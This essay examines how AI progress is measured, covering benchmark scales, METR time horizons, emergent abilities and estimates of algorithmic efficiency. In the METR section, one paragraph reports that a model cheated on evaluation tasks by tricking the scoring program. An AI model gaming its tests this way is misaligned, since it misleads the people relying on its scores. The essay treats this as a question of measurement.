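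The Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, is a less clear case, because the size of the jump depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was around 400 years early. But Grace noticed that warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster, toward infinity at a definite date, here the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

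In 2012, the ImageNet error rate fell by 9.4 points, after falling by 2.4 points the year before, so by the same calculation the jump equalled 3.9 years of earlier progress. It equalled 5.1 years on the logarithmic scale and 6.7 years when measured in photographs per error. All three figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and Grace lists AlexNet, the program that won in 2012, among the cases where the group found no robust discontinuity.

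That result is weaker than it looks because the competition began in 2010, so the "earlier trend" is a single year's change. If the field had really been improving at half that rate, the three estimates would double to roughly 8, 10 and 13 years, which fall on both sides of the threshold. The bend is easier to establish than the jump because progress sped up on all three scales, although by very different amounts. Average yearly progress from 2011 to 2015 was 2.3 times the previous year's in percentage points, 5.6 times on the logarithmic scale and 18 times in photographs per error.

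Bends in the trend are common in the historical cases too. The record height for a structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then five Egyptian pyramids raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century. Grace counts the first of the five as a discontinuity, but thinks the more basic event was a change in the rate of growth. Progress in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, followed a similar course. After researchers found a new family of them in 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 to 125 kelvin in two years.

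### Sudden scores from gradual improvement

Some jumps appear because a measure doesn't register progress below a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about the speed that record-holding liners reached in 1909, but its range was a few hundred feet, so it had no effect on the record for crossing an ocean. Speed and range both improved gradually between 1903 and 1919, and the record jumped when range reached about 1,600 miles.

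AI tests often contain a threshold of this kind. Suppose that a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability p¹⁰. Now let p improve in equal steps:

| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on the whole number |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
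| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Anyone who sees only the right-hand column will think that the model could do nothing for a long time and then suddenly learned arithmetic.

In 2022 many researchers believed that large language models gained abilities suddenly, and called these abilities "emergent". Models scored near zero on a task until they reached a certain size, beyond which the score rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged this in 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They took arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 models had seemed to improve abruptly and gave partial credit based on how many symbols in the answer were wrong. With that scoring, the improvement was gradual. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain "emergent" abilities by scoring ordinary results with all-or-nothing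 rules.

Harsh scoring explains many apparent jumps, but later work found that it doesn't explain all of them. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted scores against a model's average error in predicting text, instead of its size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at multiple-choice tests, where a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the right answer and to each wrong one. The probabilities of the wrong answers change erratically as models grow, which makes scores hard to predict even when the underlying improvement is regular.

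Scoring with a threshold can also be appropriate. An invoice with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so a system that handles invoices can become useful suddenly. But the system itself may have improved gradually, and tracking per-digit accuracy would have let people anticipate the change well in advance.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Trends in AI are also hard to measure because most benchmarks saturate within a few years, sometimes within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by joining 38 benchmarks into one long scale. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work. Epoch AI uses the same method for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

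The method rests on one equation, which gives the score of a model m on a benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability, a single number.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope. A steep benchmark has tasks of similar difficulty, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.
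- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

Suppose two imaginary benchmarks both have a slope of 4, but one has a difficulty of 2.0 and the other 3.2. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65, a gap of 0.56. On the easier benchmark, GPT-5 should score σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.0)) = σ(2.6), or 93%. The last row of the table adds an imaginary successor that leads GPT-5 by the same 0.56.

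| Model | Capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 59% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 10% |
| Imaginary successor | 3.21 | 99% | 51% |

Although capability rises by the same amount each time, progress seems to stall on the easier benchmark and jump on the harder one.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so the team estimated them all together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. A computer adjusted the values until the equation's predictions came as close as possible to the real scores. Models with few tests in common could still be compared through other models that had taken more tests.

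The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The team therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index uses more convenient numbers, with GPT-5 at 150.

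Measured this way, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The improvement followed a fairly straight line, even though the equation contains no dates. When the team repeated the analysis with random subsets of the benchmarks, the typical rate was almost the same. They also checked whether companies had inflated the figures by concentrating on famous tests. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on those that leading companies report than on the others. That is roughly a fifth of a year's progress, and a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

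Ho and colleagues then looked for a bend by fitting two straight lines that meet at whichever date best fits the data. That date was in spring 2024 (the paper gives both March and April). The leading models gained 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. The bend came several months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of the faster progress came from non-reasoning models. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, has an estimated capability of 1.67, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as updated that October, has 1.97.

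The figure of 1.95 makes the evidence for a speed-up look stronger than it is. The team had set 2 as the threshold for an acceleration, so the result fell just short. When they built a twofold acceleration into artificial data, the test usually found it within two or three months. But when they generated data with no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the conditions. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

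### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in units of human working time. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take over each one. They run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope α describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, a slope of 1 and a horizon of one hour, the model would complete 88% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks.

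Graphs of the time horizon curve steeply upwards, while the Epoch Capabilities Index climbs in a nearly straight line, and people cite them for opposite views of how fast AI is moving. They are largely the same data on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), by the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

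By this formula, every 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year doubles it about every four months. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Each equal step in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so linear growth in Elo points means exponential growth in those odds.

METR also saw a possible speed-up in 2024, when the doubling time seemed to shorten from about seven months to about four. That would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the factor of 1.95 from the joined benchmarks.

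A model's horizon can depend heavily on how its runs are scored. In June 2026 METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated are counted as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they are counted as successes. The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the figures robust, and had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

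The low value is the relevant one for most questions about competence, because a person who wants a task done gains nothing from a model that tricks the scoring program. But a cheating run doesn't prove that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Excluding those runs avoids guessing whether it could have, though this biases the result if the model cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

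### Does any scale have equal units?

All these measurements of speed assume that a unit is the same size everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argued in the Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI meets this condition. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 5 degrees as at 25, but nobody has shown that this kind of consistency holds for points on a benchmark, units of the Epoch index or hours of time horizon.

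Lewis objects to the index's use of an S-shaped curve. The equation turns scores into distances between models, and those distances depend on which curve is chosen. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data can't determine which curve is right. Lewis accepts that this choice makes little difference to the broad trend. He thinks a deeper assumption matters more, that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all do so. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

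Ho and colleagues also found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whereas many users felt that it was smaller. They suggested two explanations: companies had released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the improvement gradually, and data on the oldest models are sparse. Lewis replies that nobody should expect the estimated distances to match impressions, because the distances are products of the statistical model's assumptions. The scores cannot settle this, because there is no independent measure of how large the two steps were.

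Time horizons seem safer because an hour is a fixed unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier LessWrong post, counts them among the few measures with natural units. Lewis disagrees, citing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which have horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If each minute represented the same amount of ability, this routine update would have added more ability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids that absurd result, because the update is then about 1.3 doublings. But someone who chooses that scale because the result looks more sensible is relying on an impression of how large the advance was, which the measurement was supposed to replace.

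Lewis suggests that logarithms seem to work because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty relative to that person's ability. A mathematics student might spend an hour on a problem that would take an untrained adult months of study, but we wouldn't say that the student is a thousand times as able. On this account, the exponential curve reflects how people's working times vary, and AI may be improving at a steady rate. It also means that a task's length depends on who does it. For example, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside programmers at tasks taken from METR's own code.

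#### Tests designed around the models they measure

The most serious challenge to the 2024 speed-up is that people write new benchmarks to separate current or upcoming models, so the measure changes along with the thing it measures. Around the time of the speed-up, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. Similarly, if an athletics club replaced half of its events with sprints just as a generation of sprinters joined, the average points per athlete would rise faster without any change in training.

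Lewis looked for signs of this in Epoch's data and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so they separate models more sharply. METR's tasks are similarly divided. The shortest quarter are mostly single steps of software work, and most of the rest come from a different collection of longer tasks. The horizon began to rise faster at about the point when models had finished with the first group and were moving into the second. A long task, like the ten-digit number above, requires the model to get many steps right in a row, so a small improvement per step makes a large difference to the success rate.

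Because of the seam, a model's estimated horizon can fall when the model does better, which shouldn't happen with a measure of ability. If someone edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon drops by about a quarter. The extra passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

If Lewis is right, the index and the time horizon don't confirm each other, because both switched to harder reasoning tasks as reasoning improved. But his evidence also fits other explanations, as he acknowledges. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the equation already accounts for that. Older benchmarks may also look flatter because most models in the data are recent and score near the top of them. His comparison used a rough split at 2024, and he had to look up some of the release dates himself.

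One way to test the idea is to re-estimate the trend using only benchmarks older than the models they score. Another is to use a set of benchmarks with equal slopes that covers the years on both sides of the bend. When a commenter proposed the first test, Lewis guessed that the speed-up would remain but be slightly weaker. Ho and colleagues tried random subsets, but these don't settle the question. They tested the average rate of progress rather than the bend, and a random subset has the same shift towards reasoning as the full set. For now, a speed-up in 2024 is plausible, but the claim that progress doubled in speed has little support.

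#### Replies and proposed remedies

Other commenters mostly accepted the argument but disputed what follows from it. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis. Another pointed out that even equal steps in temperature are not equally difficult, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers manage anyway by deciding which outcome they need to predict and checking whether the available measurements predict it.

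A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed giving models Elo ratings, as in chess, by treating each benchmark as a set of matches that the higher-scoring model wins. The unit then has a clear meaning, the odds that one model outscores another. But a model can win consistently without being much better. Lewis gives the example of Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will offer Alice the job nearly every time, while an employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose her little more often than Bob. Alice's rating would be far above Bob's in the first case and only slightly above it in the second, even though their productivity is the same in both.

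Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem either. The LessWrong post argues that benchmarks share so many biases that twenty of them showing the same trend might count as only about three independent observations.

### What an ordering can support

The ranking of systems stays the same under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. The relative sizes of the differences between scores stay the same only if the new scale is the old one multiplied by a positive constant, perhaps with another constant added, as when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. A change of scale can therefore alter whether progress appears to have jumped, even when it leaves the ranking unchanged.

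| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B at this kind of task | An ordering |
| This system is the first to pass a stated milestone | An ordering |
| Freely available models match the leading ones about a year later | An ordering, and dates |
| Progress is speeding up or slowing down | Equal units |
| This advance was larger than the last one | Equal units |
| We are halfway to human ability | Equal units and a true zero |
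| This jump was worth ten years of earlier progress | Equal units, and a reliable earlier trend |

Systems with different strengths may not even have a clear ranking. The LessWrong post describes two Gemini 3 models tested on FrontierMath. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much weight each group of problems is given.

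Some claims that need equal units can still be supported, because they hold on every scale that anyone has a reason to use. Explosive power jumped in 1945 whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential. ImageNet classifiers improved faster after 2011 whether progress is measured in percentage points, logarithms or photographs per error. A claim that holds only on some scales, such as the claim that image recognition slowed down after 2012, describes the graph rather than the progress. People can also judge some differences without a scale. Lewis notes that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly wider than the one between Iceland and the United States, although nobody could say how many times wider.

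Forecasts are a partial exception to the rule. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether a line that has been straight so far will stay straight, even on a distorted scale. It may well do so, and predicting next year's scores on the Epoch index requires only a regular trend. The forecaster needs equal units to say what those scores will mean. The trend can also change. When reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the straight line through earlier results slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

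Extending a trend can produce an implausible forecast even when the units are meaningful. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad available, since a dollar has a definite meaning and people care about it directly. A commenter replied that extending the trend in Anthropic's revenue for about three years would make the company's income equal to that of the rest of the world economy.

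## Tracing a gain to new ideas, computing power, data or engineering

Extending a trend is safer when the forecaster knows what produced it. A system's score can rise because its developers had a new idea, bought more computing power, found better data, or did better engineering, such as tuning settings and writing faster code. They usually do all of these between one model and the next, so researchers can't separate the causes by comparing the two scores alone. Researchers have three ways to separate them: changing one component of a system and leaving the rest alone, giving an old method the same resources as a new one, or comparing many models statistically to estimate how much of the improvement computing power explains.

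### Changing one component at a time

An ablation is an experiment that tests how much of a result depends on one component. The researcher trains the system with the component and again with it removed or swapped, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results.

In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a series of such swaps on a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. As far as Karpathy knew, it was the earliest practical use of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. He believed the original images no longer existed, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST, a larger collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with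 102 for the original.

Karpathy then added later techniques without adding any training images. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| The 1989 method, rebuilt | 82 |
| A modern way of scoring the network's answers during training | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 43 |
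| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, with simpler artificial neurons (ReLU) | 32 |

Modern techniques alone removed about 60% of the errors. They also needed nearly four times as much training, but Karpathy had found that extra training improved the original method only slightly.

More data helped as well. With 50,000 training images, the 1989 method made 54 errors and the modernised version made 24. The share of the whole improvement, from 82 errors to 24, that came from data depends on which change is counted first, and either order is valid. If the techniques come first, they remove 50 errors and the data removes another 8, or 14% of the total. If the data comes first, it removes 28 errors, or 48%. The contributions overlap because extra images, random shifts and dropout all make it harder for the network to memorise its training set.

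An ablation therefore measures what a component adds to one particular system. The second row of the table looks like a step backwards because the new scoring let the network memorise its training images perfectly. The scoring could have quite a different effect in the finished system, where dropout and shifted images prevent memorising, but measuring that would take another run.

It is also hard to change only one factor at a time. Karpathy's run of the 1989 method on 50,000 images made 100 passes through them, while the original run made 23 passes through 7,291 images. His network therefore processed about 30 times as many images, counting repeats, so some of the gain attributed to data may have come from computing power.

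### What changed between 1989 and 2012

After reaching 32 errors, Karpathy tried several other modern techniques, but none of them helped. He concluded that large further gains would require a bigger network, and that anyone trying this in 1989 would not have had enough computing power.

By 2012 that limit was much higher. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.2 million photographs. It had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the digit reader and learned from about 165 times as many images. The team trained it on graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations at once.

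In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy (2022) writes that LeCun would easily have recognised AlexNet's design and training method in 1989. He says AlexNet's creators did the "final assembly", and gives most of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster and hard drives larger, and to those who built the software for programming GPUs. He also credits Google's image search, which supplied the first guesses at ImageNet's labels, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where paid workers corrected them.

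The digit experiment supports only part of that account. It shows that ideas from after 1989 could make a large difference even at the old scale, and AlexNet used two of them, ReLU and dropout. To divide the credit for 2012, someone would have to train a network of AlexNet's size on ImageNet with the 1989 techniques and measure how far it fell short. Karpathy's 60% can't replace that experiment, because a technique's value can change with the size of the network. He notes that some later inventions matter only in much larger networks, where they keep training stable. A test on a network with 9,760 parameters would miss their value.

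### Giving the old method the same budget and tuning

People who propose a new method usually compare it with published results for older ones, which may come from smaller, less carefully tuned networks. Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters. In a fair comparison, researchers retrain the old method with the new method's network, data and computing power, and spend as much effort tuning it.

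In metric learning, such a comparison removed most of several years' apparent progress. The field trains networks to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. In the late 2010s, its papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced much of this gain to unequal conditions. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50 for its own method but the weaker GoogleNet for rival methods. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 picked a correct nearest match on a standard set of car photographs 43.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for GoogleNet, so the new method started almost ten points ahead.

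Other papers prepared their training images with a better technique than the one they described. The code for one 2019 paper contained a detail, not mentioned in the paper, that added two points on a set of bird photographs. Most papers also chose their settings, or when to stop training, by looking at accuracy on the test images. That makes a reported score too high, because some settings happen to suit those images by luck. Karpathy's digit experiment has the same weakness, since he watched the test errors as he added techniques.

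Musgrave and colleagues retrained the methods with the same network, image preparation and output size, and tuned each with the same automated search on images outside the test set. Most methods then performed about equally well, and the team called the real improvement over the years "marginal at best". Someone who moved from a GoogleNet system to the ResNet50 one would probably still have got better search results. The mistake was to credit the new metric-learning method with a gain that came from the stronger network.

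The same problem appears in language model training. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch of examples, and AdamW has long been the standard one. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer reaches the same result with 1.4 to 2 times less training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models with up to about 0.5 billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer's hyperparameters one at a time until no change helped.

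Several of the earlier papers had run AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could double AdamW's speed on a small model, a gain as large as most claimed for new optimizers. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best alternatives, such as Muon and Soap, adjust the parameters of a layer together as a matrix, while AdamW treats each parameter separately. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

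Two optimizers can need different settings to be equally well tuned. Weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a related optimizer. Using one value for both would make at least one perform worse than it could.

The results for larger models are still open to dispute, because a full search for their best settings takes too much computing power. Wen and colleagues chose settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models by extending the pattern they found in smaller ones. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives separate rules for how each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay should change as a model grows. With these rules, Muon and Soap stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.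 The advantage quickly disappeared when the researchers used a cruder way of choosing the learning rate.

Small tuning mistakes matter because a language model's error falls very slowly as computing power increases. Qiu and colleagues approximate the error L as proportional to C^−α, where C is computing power and α can be as low as 0.05. A small percentage change in error then corresponds to a percentage change in computing power 1/α times as large, or 20 times when α is 0.05. If poor settings raise a method's error by 2%, the method appears to need about 40% more computing power, which is as large as the whole advantage in dispute.

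Both teams' results count against a general twofold speed-up. They disagree about whether the 1.4-fold gain holds in larger models, and the answer depends on whose settings were closer to the best available. An equal-budget comparison can reveal a weak baseline, but it can't prove that either method was run with its best settings.

### Separating computing power from efficiency

Ablations and fair comparisons require access to the systems, and companies don't repeat their largest training runs with parts removed. To study the industry as a whole, researchers instead collect data on many models and estimate statistically how much of the improvement comes from computing power alone.

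The usual measure is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A method is more efficient if it needs less computing power to reach the same level of performance, so one that needs a third as much as the old method is three times as efficient.

Suppose that the computing power used to train leading models grows 5-fold in a year and efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute grows 15-fold, which means that the new models perform as well as the old method would have with 15 times the computing power. The two factors multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

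ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10.

If computing power grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, computing power accounts for ln 5 ÷ ln 15, or about 59% of the growth. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, computing power accounts for ln 5 ÷ ln 30, or about 47%. Which of the two contributed more can therefore depend on whether efficiency grew threefold or sixfold, and published estimates differ by much more than that.

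Estimates of efficiency gains differ partly because researchers don't observe efficiency directly. They subtract the improvement that extra computing power would have produced and attribute the remainder to efficiency, along with anything else they fail to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain.

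Ho and colleagues, whose joined scale of benchmarks gives each model a single capability number C, estimated efficiency with the equation

C = k log F + b.

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP), k is the capability gained from more computing power, and b represents the quality of the methods. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold each year.

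The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, while the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20-fold. Extra computing power seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the industry's improvement is attributed to efficiency. The team didn't know why that family differed. Including the uncertainty within each family, the estimates range from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold.

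Other estimates fall inside that range. In 2024, an earlier team that also included Anson Ho analysed hundreds of language models and found a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.83-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, counting all training. The last column shows what each figure would mean if computing power grew 5-fold a year.

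| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of growth from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 team, language models of 2012–2023 | 2.83× | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× (1 to 50) | 47% (29 to 100) |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9× (3 to 40) | 42% (30 to 59) |
| Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× (2 to 50) | 41% (29 to 70) |

The rows measure somewhat different things. The most capable model in a given month often leads because of a huge budget, and a smaller model may use better methods. Ho's best guess also includes post-training, in which developers train a language model further after its initial training, for example to reason at length before answering. The other estimates largely leave out post-training because companies publish little about how much computing power it takes.

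Sparse data makes the estimates vary more. Companies often keep the amount of compute they use for training secret, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. Some researchers pick a level of performance and track which model reaches it with the least training compute, but with only a handful of models per level, this can produce absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year or even 5¹²-fold (about 244 million). Even the more careful studies that Epoch AI compares give rates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

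Assumptions add to the disagreement. The 2024 analysis treated all developers at a given date as equally efficient, but some have better methods than others. If those developers also have unusually large or small budgets, its estimate mixes the effect of their methods with the effect of their spending. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower, and Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating.

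### Ideas whose value grows with scale

Ho gives another reason to doubt the high estimates. A 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are broadly similar.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing innovations by experiment. They started with a small transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017 that relates all the words of a passage to one another directly, while the older LSTM reads them one at a time. In a series of ablations, they swapped individual parts, such as the optimizer or the way the network marks word order, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

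Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate reductions, including the one from replacing LSTMs, came to 21.7-fold, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold reduction because their contributions overlapped, as with Karpathy's digits. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, brought the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger.

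Scale could explain most of that gap. The standard accounting assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of computing power in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues instead let the saving vary with computing power C. They define it as a function f(C), such that the new method performs as well with C/f(C) as the old method does with C.

An old method's avoidable error might shrink in proportion to C^−0.08 and a new one's in proportion to C^−0.10, where C is computing power measured in multiples of a small experiment in which the two perform equally. The new method would then match the old one with only C^0.8, so f(C) = C^0.2. The new idea saves nothing in the small experiment, but it needs only a tenth of the computing power when the old method uses 100,000 times as much as in that experiment, and a hundredth when the old method uses ten billion times as much.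 Someone who ran only the small experiment would discard an idea that saves a lot of computing power at larger scales.

The team found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. By contrast, removing the main improvements made to transformers after 2017 hardly affected how quickly performance improved with scale.

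A change in how developers balance model size against training data also grew in value as computing budgets rose. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published guidance that favoured larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the scale Kaplan's team tested, but the advantage of the 2022 recipe grows at larger scales.

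Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured trends to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The last column is in logarithmic terms.

| Change | Estimated saving in 2023 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, with Kaplan's guidance | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| The other improvements counted | 2.6× | 12% |
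| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the estimated gain, and the total is within a factor of seven of the 2024 figure. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a millionth of that compute, the same innovations might cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. Most of the gain was therefore available only to developers who could afford large training runs.

A steady rise in efficiency can also look like rapid algorithmic progress when a developer has no new ideas. If a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer, keeps the design fixed for years and increases the budget every year, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but stays at about 2-fold relative to an ordinary transformer.

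If that pattern holds, efficiency will grow more slowly when budgets grow more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, AI systems that automated AI research might invent better algorithms quickly but still need more chips before those algorithms could raise capability.

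The weak point is the size of the extrapolation. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 20 million. According to Epoch AI, none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on the same trends continuing for several more powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25% in either direction, the two changes kept their majority share, but the 352-fold figure is sensitive to that gap. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

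The study also stops at 2023 and doesn't cover reasoning models. Ho points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which two ideas that depend on scale can't easily explain. He thinks better data is a more natural explanation.

### Efficiency is not a count of ideas

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to using "algorithmic progress" for all gains that computing power doesn't explain. Developers have moved from training on raw web pages to training on filtered text and synthetic data, which other models write. A model that learns from better text reaches the same score with less training, which counts as a gain in efficiency even when the model's design hasn't changed.

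Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of data and model recipes separately. They trained small models on different combinations of published recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while replacing the model recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold given by multiplying the two separate gains.

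The ratio may not apply to leading models. Small networks have little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering probably helps them more than large ones. Patel and Han tested their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, did badly on these, perhaps because much of it is computer code, patents and scientific papers. The collections might have ranked differently on a programming test. Many improvements to models also make very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs.

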